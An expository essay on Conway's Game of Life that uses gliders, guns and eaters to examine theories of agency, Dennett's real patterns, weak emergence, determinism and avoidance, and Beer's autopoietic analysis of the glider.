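# Agent-like patterns in Conway's Game of Life, and what they can and cannot show about minds

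## The Game of Life, its common patterns, and what is meant by an agent

Conway's Game of Life, usually just called Life, is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a set of states, which all change together according to one local rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it around 1970. The player only chooses which cells start out live, and the rule determines everything after that. Some patterns travel across the grid, while others repeat forever or produce copies of smaller patterns. Life is also Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough space and time. Philosophers, artificial-life researchers and AI alignment researchers have treated some of these patterns as very small examples of an individual, a knower, an optimiser or an agent. Whether they are right depends partly on how the grid works and partly on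 what "agent" means.

### The rule and where it came from

The grid is an infinite plane of square cells. Each cell is either live or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. All cells update at once, so a cell that has just come alive does not affect its neighbours until the next step.

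Life reached the public in October 1970 through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Conway experimented for a long time before settling on this rule. According to *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970), Conway wanted a population whose fate was hard to predict. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, but some should appear to grow that way. Some simple patterns should also change for a long time before they die out, stop changing or fall into a cycle.

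The idea of such a grid is older than Life. In the 1940s John von Neumann set out to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. According to a follow-up column by Gardner, von Neumann first imagined a machine that roamed a warehouse picking out parts, then moved the problem onto a grid of cells at the suggestion of his friend Stanislaw Ulam. He proved that a configuration of about 200,000 cells would reproduce itself on a grid where each cell had 29 possible states and four neighbours, instead of the eight in Life. *Conway's Game of Life*, an article in the enthusiasts' online encyclopedia LifeWiki, describes Life as Conway's successful attempt to simplify von Neumann's ideas.

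### A glider in four steps

The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, a group of five live cells. Esolang's *Game of Life*, an entry in a wiki on unusual programming languages, credits the mathematician R. K. Guy with finding it in 1969. Here it is over four steps, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
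. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Row numbers start at the top and column numbers at the left, so (2,3) means row 2, column 3. Counting neighbours gives the following changes.

| Step | Cells that die | Cells that come alive | Cells that stay live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) and (3,1), one live neighbour each | (2,1), (4,2) | (2,3), (3,2), (3,3) |
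| 2 | (2,1), one live neighbour; (3,2), four | (3,1), (4,3) | (2,3), (3,3), (4,2) |
| 3 | (2,3) and (3,1), one live neighbour each | (2,2), (3,4) | (3,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,2), one live neighbour; (3,3), four | (2,3), (4,4) | (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) |

After two steps, the glider's starting shape is reflected across the diagonal and shifted. Geometers call this a glide reflection, which gives the glider its name. After four steps, the original shape returns, one row down and one column to the right.

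The shape travels while the cells stay fixed, much as a wave runs round a stadium while the spectators stay in their seats. The only changes were eight deaths and eight births. None of the five original cells stayed live throughout. Cell (3,3) lasted longest and died at the fourth step. Cell (2,3) is live at the start and at the end, but it died in between. *Emergence Explained* emphasizes that the rules only turn individual cells on and off and contain no glider algorithm.

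### The common patterns

A pattern that does not change is called a still life. The most common is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells, each with three live neighbours. An oscillator returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. For example, the blinker, a row of three live cells, alternates between horizontal and vertical with period 2. Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023) completed a proof that oscillators of every period exist in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*. The last two missing periods were 19 and 41. Patterns that repeat in a new place, like the glider, are called spaceships.

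A gun is an oscillator that emits spaceships. Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. In November 1970 Bill Gosper's group at MIT won the money with a gun that fires a new glider every 30 steps. Gosper also found the eater, a still life of seven cells. When a glider hits it in the right place, the glider disappears and the eater is briefly damaged, then returns to its old shape.

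Gliders also appear without anyone designing them. A small random patch of live and dead cells, which enthusiasts call a soup, usually changes for a while and then settles into scattered still lifes and oscillators, called ash, while a few gliders may escape. The R-pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle, by which time it has sent off six gliders and left eight blocks, four blinkers, four beehives (a six-cell still life) and three other small still lifes. The Catagolue project runs soups by computer and counts the objects that remain. When Brown and colleagues wrote, it had tested more than 450 trillion soups and counted over 12 quadrillion objects, or about 27 per soup.

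### What kind of world the grid is

Most arguments about agents in Life turn on a few properties of the grid that hold whatever patterns are on it.

The Game of Life is deterministic. Each generation is, in LifeWiki's phrase, "a pure function of the one before", with no chance and no outside input. If a glider appears at some spot after a thousand steps, the starting grid determined that it would.

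A cell's next state depends only on itself and the eight cells around it, so no effect can spread more than one cell per step. Conway called this limit the speed of light. After *n* steps, a cell's state can depend only on the starting states of the cells in the square of side 2*n* + 1 centered on it, or 81 cells after four steps. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, a quarter of the limit, and Gardner reports a proof by Conway that no pattern can travel diagonally any faster. A pattern can therefore "respond" to an event elsewhere on the grid only after the event's effects have reached it, cell by cell.

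Life loses information because different grids can become the same grid one step later. A block on the grid now may have been the same block one step ago, or three cells in an L shape, and the present grid is not enough to tell which. Gardner gives another example, due to the computer scientist Alvy Ray Smith, in which one five-by-five square is empty and another has a single live cell in the middle. After one step the central nine cells of both are dead, whatever lies outside the squares. A theorem of Edward Moore implies that, because patterns can merge in this way, some patterns have no predecessor and can appear only in a starting grid. Unlike Life, some automata have reversible rules, under which no information is lost.

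Life also has no conserved quantity that plays the part of matter or energy. The number of live cells is not conserved. Gosper's gun adds five live cells to the grid every 30 steps without using anything up, and two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other and leave an empty grid.

Finally, the rule of the Game of Life refers only to cells and their neighbours, so it doesn't define where one object, such as a glider or a block, ends and another begins. Enthusiasts have therefore invented their own criteria. Brown and colleagues give the example of an oscillator of period 3 joined to one of period 4, which together repeat every 12 steps. They call this a "trivial" period-12 oscillator because no single cell in it has period 12. But if oscillators of periods 4 and 5 barely touch, a cell between them can turn on once every 20 steps. Under this criterion, that one cell makes the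 pair a genuine period-20 oscillator.

### What an agent is

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) notes that there is no agreed definition of agency. Many definitions are loose. In their well-known AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An eater easily fits this definition if we treat its corner as the sensor and the glider's disappearance as the effect.

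In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that definitions of this sort use words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agent". They collect a range of definitions from robotics, AI and theoretical biology, and give their common core as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within an environment. From this they draw three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

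To be an agent, a system must make itself a distinct individual. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an observer always had to draw the line between a system and its environment, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer to draw the line around it, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it keeps producing its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

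The system must also act instead of merely being acted on, which the authors call interactional asymmetry. This turns out to be the awkward one. It is tempting to say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and still flies where it is going. It is also tempting to look for the side with the greater statistical influence on events. Yet somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it follow almost the same path, governed by gravity and air, and the difference lies in a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that an agent at times alters the conditions of its own interaction with the world:

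```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),  where p is part of Q
```

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is all the conditions and constraints under which they affect each other. The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike. The third adds an asymmetry, in which the state of the system changes *p*, a portion of those conditions, during some interval *T*. The diver's muscles do this when they take the diver from standing on rock to free fall.

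Lastly, the system must have a norm of its own by which the interaction can go well or badly. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they serve no aim, so they are not actions. A planet has no such norm, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, and that failure matters to the bacterium, whether or not a biologist is watching, because it has to keep rebuilding itself to exist.

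The authors try the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Acts? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

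The conditions rest on a single account of the kind of system that meets them, a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if cut off from the rest. Such a network is an agent when it changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Simple living things qualify, but the authors say that life is not required, so patterns on a grid could also be candidates. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same three conditions to language models.

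### The glider under the three conditions

A glider is arguably an individual. One or two live cells on their own die at once, but the five live cells of a glider produce the next five, and each birth depends on three live neighbours inside the pattern. This is at least close to a network of processes that enable one another. The glider's cells are completely replaced over time, but organisms replace their matter too. However, a block has much the same claim to be an individual. Each of its four cells survives because of the other three, and if one is deleted, the other three restore it at the next step. Since the block meets the condition so easily, the condition may be measuring stability more than individuality. It is also unclear which cells make up the glider. One could count only the five live cells, but the pattern depends just as much on dead cells staying dead, so one could also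 count the three-by-three box around it, or that box plus a border of empty cells. Each choice gives a different system with a different environment, and the rule of the game doesn't determine which is correct.

The second condition is harder to apply. The energy test cannot be used because nothing in Life is conserved. This is a bigger problem for some versions of the theory than for others. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, ties agency to autonomous systems far from equilibrium, but Life has no thermodynamics. The equations help little either, because they require a difference between the states of things and the conditions under which things interact, and Life has only cell states and one fixed rule. A modeller can create an asymmetry by declaring certain cells to be *p*, but Barandiaran and colleagues admit that what counts as a parameter and what as a variable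 is often the modeller's choice. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward, the designer builds the agent and environment as separate things. *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022) points out that persistent patterns in a cellular automaton, by contrast, follow the same rules as everything else in their universe. When a glider meets an eater, the same sequence of births and deaths can be described as the eater destroying the glider or as the glider running into an obstacle.

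The obvious candidate for a glider's norm is that it should go on being a glider. It can fail to meet this norm because, although its cells cannot break the rule of the game, the glider can cease to exist. But it is hard to show that this outcome is bad *for the glider* and not just what an observer calls death. The bacterium has a norm because it would decay if it stopped working, whereas a glider alone on an empty grid will continue forever without having to guard against anything. The glider becomes fragile only when other patterns are near, and the question then is whether any change it undergoes counteracts the threat. A glider that survives an encounter because the other pattern happened to be harmless is like the kitten, in that it did nothing to bring about the good outcome.

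By this definition, a glider in empty space is at best a candidate individual, with no evident norm or way of acting. It can still be useful as a model, because Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow that a model can be used to explore one aspect of agency without meeting all three conditions. Some writers call a pattern with some but not all of the features a proto-agent.

They also say that an ideal definition, applied to a simulation with unlabelled variables, should almost automatically separate system from environment, identify the norms and determine whether an agent is present. Life is close to such a simulation, since it is a field of unlabelled ones and zeros, but they concede that their own definition is not yet complete. For now, people make these choices themselves, and they choose differently. Baltieri's (2023) lecture slides, *A history of studies of agency*, map systems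 ranging from rolling balls and hurricanes to plants and robots. "Game of Life?" was added to the map, which by the end had two entries for Life: gliders, and "Something in Game of Life?"

Anyone who finds an agent on the grid therefore has three questions to answer:

- **What is picked out as the agent?** It might be five live cells, a box of cells, a shape followed through time, or a whole computer built out of gliders.
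- **By what criterion?** Self-maintenance is one possibility. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* instead makes modelling the hallmark, and also discusses a proposal that starts from a statistical measure of how well a pattern holds together. These need not select the same patterns.
- **Compared with what?** If a block, or a piece of ash, meets the criterion as well as the glider does, then meeting it says little about agency. If only the glider meets it, there is still the bacterium to compare it with.

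## A chess computer made of gliders, and whether patterns are real things

One candidate for an agent on the grid, a whole computer built out of gliders, comes from an argument about beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked whether people really have beliefs, or whether "belief" is a word that neuroscientists will one day drop. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to replace the concept of belief with a better one. Dennett wanted a position in between. On his view, saying what people believe describes a pattern in their behaviour, and the pattern is real because it allows others to predict what they will do. He first tried the idea out on simpler patterns, most of them from Life.

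### A test for real patterns

Dennett's test compares two ways of sending a picture, such as one made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits and works for any picture. If the picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, the sender can use a much shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white" and so on, with a list of the exceptions. A picture of pure noise can't be shortened this way. Dennett takes this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

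A glider passes easily. Suppose one crosses an otherwise empty window of 100 by 100 cells, and somebody wants to record every step from 0 to 100.

| Description | Rough cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Every cell at every moment | 101 × 10,000 = 1,010,000 |
| Every cell at the start, plus the rule of Life | 10,000 + 18 = 10,018 |
| The glider's three-by-three box and its position at the start, plus the rule | 9 + 14 + 18 = 41 |
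| The same box and position, the glider's next three shapes, and its shift after four steps | about 75 |

The rule takes 18 bits because a live or dead cell can have zero to eight live neighbours, which makes 18 cases, and each case needs one bit for its outcome. The position takes 14 bits because the box fits into the window in 9,604 places. Sending just the word "glider" would seem to take even fewer bits, but Dennett rules this out. A code made of names would need a name for every possible picture, and the names would then be as long as the dot-by-dot lists.

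The count also shows a difference between shortening a description and saving work, which the test leaves vague. Because Life is deterministic, every run can be compressed to its starting grid plus the rule, even a run that starts from noise. The glider description in the last row is a little longer than the cell description above it, but it takes less work to use. To find the glider after 100 steps, someone using the rule must update 10,000 cells a hundred times, or at least the 25 cells in and around the glider. Someone who knows how gliders move can divide 100 by 4 and shift the shape 25 rows down and 25 columns right. On an infinite grid, the same division gives the glider's place after a million steps. Dennett states his test in bits, but when he discusses Life he mostly talks about saving work.

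Noise also does more damage in Life than in a picture of bars. A stray dot in the picture means the sender needs a few extra bits, but the bars stay as they were. If somebody deletes the top cell of the glider drawn in the previous section, however, the other four cells turn into a beehive in three steps and never move again. After that, predictions based on the glider description are wrong at every step.

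### From gliders to a computer

A glider can serve as a bit. Gosper's gun fires a glider every 30 steps, so a designer can divide time into slots of 30 steps and read a glider in a slot as 1 and an empty slot as 0. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau (2002) describes how guns, eaters and other patterns then act as logic gates, the switches used to build computers. This works because two gliders that meet at right angles can destroy each other without leaving debris.

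Let a gun's stream, G, have a glider in every slot. It crosses the path of a signal A at right angles, then the path of a second signal B, with the timing set so that gliders in the same slot collide and vanish:

| A | B | G after crossing A | G after crossing B | B after crossing G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first crossing, G has gliders only where A had none, so it carries NOT A. The gliders left in B carry A AND B. G ends up with gliders only where both signals had none, and a second gun's stream can invert that to give A OR B. Eaters absorb the unneeded gliders.

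A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a finite table of instructions while it reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Gates can implement the table. Other patterns turn gliders, so a stream of them can circulate in a loop and store a bit. The tape can consist of two stacks of symbols, one for each side of the square being read. To move along the tape, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other. According to Bedau, Conway proved that such parts can form a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Emergence Explained* cites Paul Rendell for showing that an arrangement of Life patterns can simulate a Turing machine.

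Dennett quotes an estimate by the science writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal Turing machine would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it could not make out the gliders.

### Three stances towards one grid

A universal machine can run a chess program, and Dennett imagines one playing against itself on the grid. He describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what it will do next. The physical stance predicts from the laws of physics or, in Life, from the game's rule. The design stance treats a thing as made to perform certain functions and assumes it will perform them. The intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, reports that Dennett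 is sometimes willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat.

| Stance | What the predictor talks about | How to predict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cells | Apply the rule to every cell | Nothing, short of a slip in the working |
| Design, lower level | Gliders, guns, eaters | Use known speeds and collisions | Debris hits one of the parts |
| Design, higher level | Symbols and machine states | Follow the program | Debris breaks the machine |
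| Intentional | Chess positions and moves | Find the best move | Debris breaks the machine, or the program plays badly |

A person can find White's best move in a few minutes, while predicting it from the physical stance requires computing the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. The quicker prediction is sometimes wrong. The vocabulary also changes between levels. At the level of gliders, a single object travels across the grid and disappears when it meets an eater. Generalisations at this level hold only "usually", or as long as nothing gets in the way.

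To use the higher levels, the predictor also has to know which streams of gliders stand for which symbols or moves. Dennett accepts that more than one reading may fit. Two people could agree on everything a machine will do but read it as two different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. Dennett thinks no further fact would settle the disagreement. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to be its own and not an observer's. It is hard to call the chess computer an agent in this sense, because a move may count as a blunder under only one of the available readings.

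A glider is a real pattern by Dennett's test, but nobody gains anything by treating it as a believer. Saying that it wants to go south-east and believes the way is clear predicts nothing that its speed and direction don't already predict, and makes the prediction no easier. Treating the chess computer as a believer does make it vastly easier to predict. Whether it therefore has beliefs depends on whether Dennett is right that predictive success is enough. Fodor would still want to find structures inside it that match those beliefs. He might find them in a machine that stores chess positions as symbols, but that point doesn't depend on the machine being built in Life.

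### What Turing-completeness establishes

Life patterns can run any program. If thinking consists in running the right program, then some Life pattern thinks.

The reasoning is valid, but all the controversy is about its starting supposition, and Life contributes only the least disputed step. Bedau is sympathetic to explaining large things by small ones, yet he lists the felt qualities of consciousness and the finer content of thoughts among the things that have so far resisted such explanation. Anyone who doubts that a program could have these will doubt it just as much for a program running on gliders. Whether a simulated creature would have experiences is a further question.

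Even if the conclusion is true, it implies nothing about gliders. A glider in the thinking pattern does the job of a voltage pulse in a laptop, and a laptop can play chess without its pulses playing chess. Engineers could make the same gates out of relays or water valves. The argument also works for every other universal system. One of these, Rule 110, is a single row of two-state cells, each of which responds only to itself and its two neighbors. Turing-completeness is therefore no better a reason to look for minds in Life than in Rule 110 or a computer built from valves. The argument also shows only that a suitable starting grid exists, and a random grid might never evolve into anything close to one.

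*Emergence Explained* points out that mathematicians developed the theory of Turing machines independently of Conway's rule, but that its results apply to any grid on which somebody can build a Turing machine, including Life's. The paper calls this downward entailment. For example, Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop, so no general method can decide whether a Life pattern will ever settle into an unchanging or repeating state.

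### Properties that only a simulation reveals

Bedau uses a similar difficulty to define a kind of emergence. He calls a large-scale property *weakly emergent* if someone who knew every fact about the cells could derive it, but only by simulating the system step by step. Even a perfect calculator would have to go through the same steps, though it would do so faster. Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which a whole has powers that its parts cannot explain at all. He thinks science has found no use for that idea.

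Bedau compares Life with other rules on the same grid. In "All Life", every cell is live at the next step regardless of the previous state, so nobody needs a simulation to predict the result. In "3-3 Life", birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, and every starting grid soon collapses into a few still lifes and blinkers. In "2-2 Life", both require exactly two, and almost every start grows into a chaotic slime that spreads without end. Experiments reveal these general tendencies, but finding out exactly which blinkers will remain requires running the grid. Bedau's example from Life itself is the R-pentomino, which has to be simulated to learn when it stops growing. His definition requires that no shortcut exist, but he does not prove this.

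A lone glider fits the definition of weak emergence badly, because the definition excludes shortcuts and four steps of simulation are enough to work out the glider's position at every later time. Bedau counts being a glider gun as a weakly emergent property, though a gun's behavior is also predictable after one full period. He allows that some properties are easier to derive without simulation than others, and the glider's are among the easier ones. The debris of an R-pentomino is far more emergent than a glider, but nobody has proposed that the debris is an agent, so being hard to predict cannot be enough to make a pattern agent-like.

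### Whether a glider causes anything

The computer scientist Russ Abbott calls gliders epiphenomenal in *Emergence Explained*. He means that a glider is just another way of perceiving what the cells are doing and has no causal power, since only the rule turns cells on. He adds that a run goes the same way whether or not anybody notices the gliders in it.

That last remark proves little, because a rock breaks a window whether or not anybody notices the rock. Bedau takes the better argument for Abbott's side from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the earlier states of the cells are enough to bring about the later ones, nothing is left for the glider to cause.

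Bedau answers with the example of a gun that fires a glider every 46 steps and a single cell in the gliders' path. When a glider reaches the cell, it is live for four steps, then dead for 42 until the next glider arrives. Bedau says the gun causes this rhythm. The gun is just its cells, arranged in a certain way and followed through time, so its influence is not separate from theirs. It works by the rule of Life, so it does not break that rule.

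Bedau argues that the gun is more than a convenient name for a lot of cells. He imagines an irregular heap of debris that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. The histories of its cells fully explain those gliders. They don't fully explain six gliders from a gun, because the gun would have sent the same stream again if something had destroyed the first six, and a gun with a different arrangement of cells could have produced it too. A list of what each cell did leaves these facts out, much as a list of every car's movements leaves out the transit strike that would have jammed the roads whichever cars were on them.

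Dennett defends a similar view in a footnote. He says that anybody who finds a reliable predictive pattern has found a causal power, because they can change one thing and see what else changes. For example, a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than its colour or lettering does.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Abbott accepts that calculations about gliders give true results about cells, and Bedau accepts that the rule determines the state of every cell. They disagree about whether a dependable "if this had been different, that would have been different" is enough for causation, or whether only the lowest-level forces count as causes. Bedau's side has the better case, because Abbott's standard denies causal power to too much. He applies it to billiard balls as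 well as gliders, and calls it shorthand to say that one ball pushes another. A bacterium would not cause itself to swim by that standard either. The standard therefore cannot show that gliders in particular are unable to act.

### Avoidance in a deterministic world

If patterns can cause things, perhaps some can also prevent them. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett described Life patterns as avoiding harm, in order to make determinism look less threatening to free will. People who design large patterns want parts that survive collisions, and so they choose parts that can absorb, deflect or move away from whatever hits them, or repair themselves afterwards. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out the argument that Dennett builds on this, which runs roughly as follows:

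1. Some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms.
2. If something avoids a harm, that harm was avoidable.
3. So in some deterministic worlds not everything is inevitable.
4. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

The obvious objection is that only what did happen on the grid was ever going to happen, so nothing prevented anything. Dennett replied with the example of a baseball, in the book and again in the *Reason* interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*. Somebody sees a ball coming and ducks. The ball "was going to" hit them, in the ordinary sense, and ducking prevented it, even if physics determined in advance that they would duck. He also distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the idea that something will happen whatever anybody does. In a deterministic world, what people do still affects what happens. The *Times Higher Education* review *Informavores have choices* found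 the argument convincing.

Steward disagreed with Dennett. Believers in inevitability say that whatever *does* happen had to happen. Pointing to avoided harms does not contradict them, because they never said those harms were inevitable. Dennett needs the further claim that the avoided harm could have happened instead. When a golfer who has missed a short putt says "I could have holed it", Dennett thinks the claim is about slightly different situations, in some of which the ball goes in. But if "could" depends on which situations one compares, then so does "inevitable". Other outcomes occur only when the starting situation differs, even slightly. Determinism, which Dennett himself defines as there being exactly one physically possible future at any instant, therefore does imply inevitability if one compares only identical starts. Dennett also appeals to the fact that "inevitable" once meant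 "unavoidable", and asks who is supposed to be unable to do the avoiding. Steward replies that a word's meaning can move beyond its origins.

Dennett could answer that nobody cares about the stricter sense. Fischer (2003), reviewing the book, disagreed on this point, though like Dennett he thought people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. He argues that when people think about what they are free to do, they picture paths that branch off from the actual past, rather than a slightly different past for each path.

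An eater recovers when a glider hits it in the right place, whereas a block can disappear along with the glider. The eater has a capacity that the block lacks, and an observer who knows this can predict which of them will survive. Dennett is right that this difference exists even though Life is deterministic. But finding it requires comparing several starting grids, and on any one of them the eater's survival was as fixed as the block's destruction. Steward thinks the remaining choice is largely about words. One can say that the eater avoids destruction while admitting that its destruction could not have happened, or one can keep "avoid" for cases where destruction could have happened and deny that anything in Life avoids anything.

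The baseball comparison also overstates what an eater can do. A batter can duck because light from the ball arrives before the ball does, but a glider crossing empty space sends nothing ahead of it. An eater in its path does not change until the glider is within two cells, so it cannot dodge and can only recover from the collision. To move out of the way in time, a pattern would need an outlying part that the glider disturbed first.

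## The glider as a self-maintaining individual

An eater restores its shape after a collision, and a glider renews its shape even when nothing disturbs it. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that all living things share a certain kind of self-maintenance, which they named autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". Since 2004 Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has used the glider to work out their theory cell by cell.

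### What autopoiesis is

Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis written under Beer, explains why a biologist might want such a theory. The usual lists of activities characteristic of life have exceptions, such as the mule, which is alive but cannot reproduce. Lists of molecules are no better, because a random mixture of the right molecules is not alive, and an organism constantly replaces its molecules. Neither kind of list helps much in deciding when an organism has died.

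Maturana and Varela defined a living thing by how its processes depend on one another. Gaul divides their definition into two requirements. Self-production means that a network of processes makes components whose interactions keep the network going. Self-distinction means that the network also makes and maintains a spatial boundary that it depends on. A bacterium meets both requirements because its chemical reactions produce the substances that later reactions need, including the fatty molecules of the membrane that holds the cell together.

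The theory also separates a thing's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and the structure is the actual parts and relations at a given moment. Beer's example, in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, is a sealed vessel of gas. It remains a pressure vessel while the gas heats up and the molecules move and react, but if the walls melt, it loses its organisation and is no longer a pressure vessel. Similarly, an organism can change a great deal and go on living as long as its organisation stays intact.

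### From a single birth to a closed network

Beer first sketched how this could apply to a glider in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In his scheme the components are the states of cells, live or dead. A process is one application of Life's rule to a cell and its eight neighbours, and its product is the cell's next state. There are four kinds:

- production, in which a dead cell comes alive
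- destruction, in which a live cell dies
- maintenance of a live cell
- maintenance of a dead cell

On Beer's account, a glider has 22 cells, five live and 17 dead, and the dead ones form its boundary. The dead cells also count as components because the live cells change correctly only if the other cells next to them are dead, and those dead cells depend on the live ones.

One process enables another when its product is among the nine cell states that the other process starts from. In the glider drawn in the first section, cell (4,2) comes alive at step 1 because the three cells above it are live. At step 2 the new live cell takes part in nine processes, which include all four kinds:

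| Cell | Live neighbours after step 1 | What happens at step 2 | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 3 | Comes alive | Production |
| (4,3) | 3 | Comes alive | Production |
| (3,2) | 4 | Dies | Destruction |
| (3,3) | 3 | Stays live | Maintenance, live |
| (4,2) itself | 2 | Stays live | Maintenance, live |
| (4,1) | 2 | Stays dead | Maintenance, dead |
| (5,1), (5,2), (5,3) | 1 each | Stay dead | Maintenance, dead |

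The births illustrate how the chain closes. The birth at (4,2) helps cause the one at (4,3), which helps cause one at (3,4) in step 3 and then one at (4,4) in step 4. In step 5, the cell at (4,4) helps cause a birth at (5,3). This repeats the first birth one row down and one column to the right, with the same arrangement of live and dead neighbours. The glider's other processes recur in the same way.

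All this assumes that the rest of the grid is empty. Nearby patterns can change the outcome of a process at the glider's edge. Cell (4,1) in the starting glider has two live neighbours, so it stays dead if the glider is undisturbed. But three of its neighbours lie outside the glider, and if exactly one of them is live, (4,1) comes alive. Beer allows for this with "partial processes", which leave the states of the outside cells open and keep both outcomes possible.

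Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) published the complete resulting network, which has 352 processes and 5,912 links, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. A glider alternates between two shapes, each of which can have four orientations and two mirror images. This gives 16 configurations of 22 cells each, or 352 processes. A process can affect only nine others in any one step, but it has about 17 links on average because different surroundings can send the glider into different next configurations. Maturana and Varela would call the full set of interactions that the glider survives its cognitive domain. Thirty-two of the processes have incoming links but no outgoing ones. They belong to cells that the glider sheds as it moves, which Beer and colleagues call waste and leave out of the closed loop.

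The network records which processes feed which others, but not their positions on the grid. Beer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers the positions by fitting the processes together like jigsaw pieces. It produced 16 groups of processes, one for each configuration of the glider. This is a useful check that nothing is missing from the network, though the result is less surprising given that each process already contains a three-by-three piece of the pattern.

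### Which surroundings a glider survives

One can use the network to calculate which surroundings destroy a glider. People who model living things usually set such limits themselves, for instance by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical runs low. Beer and colleagues wanted to derive the limit from the individual's own organisation. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for any individual that emerges from simpler parts.

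The calculation involves 78 cells, shown here for the starting glider. Its live cells are marked # and its dead cells are marked with a dot. The 24 cells marked 1 touch the glider, and the 32 marked 2 lie just beyond them.

```
  2 2 2 2 2 2 2
  2 1 1 1 1 1 2 2
2 2 1 . . . 1 1 2
2 1 1 . # . . 1 2
2 1 . . . # . 1 2
2 1 . # # # . 1 2
2 1 . . . . . 1 2
2 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2
2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
```

The outer ring matters because the glider is about to move into some of the cells marked 1, and their next states depend partly on the cells marked 2. Since each of the 78 cells can be live or dead, there are 2^78 arrangements, or about 3 × 10^23. Beer and colleagues sorted them into three sets:

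| Arrangement | Number |
|---|---|
| Glider in the middle, which survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| Glider in the middle, which does not survive it | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the middle | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The arrangements with a glider in the middle make up its viability region. This includes the doomed ones, because the glider still exists in them. The region has 144,059,980,566,233,088 members, and the surviving share is

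```
183,360,743,800,832 / 144,059,980,566,233,088 ≈ 0.00127
```

or about 0.13%, one arrangement in 786.

This count gives equal weight to every arrangement of the 56 cells around the glider, so it doesn't measure a glider's usual chance of surviving a step. On average, about 28 of those cells would be live. Life grids are rarely that crowded for long, and once a random grid has settled, only about 2.9% of its cells are live. If each of the 56 cells were live with that probability, independently of the rest, all of them would be dead about 19% of the time, and the glider would be certain to survive. In the equal-weight count, that empty surrounding is only one of 2^56 arrangements. The 19% is a rough estimate, since real debris comes in clumps with more empty space between them.

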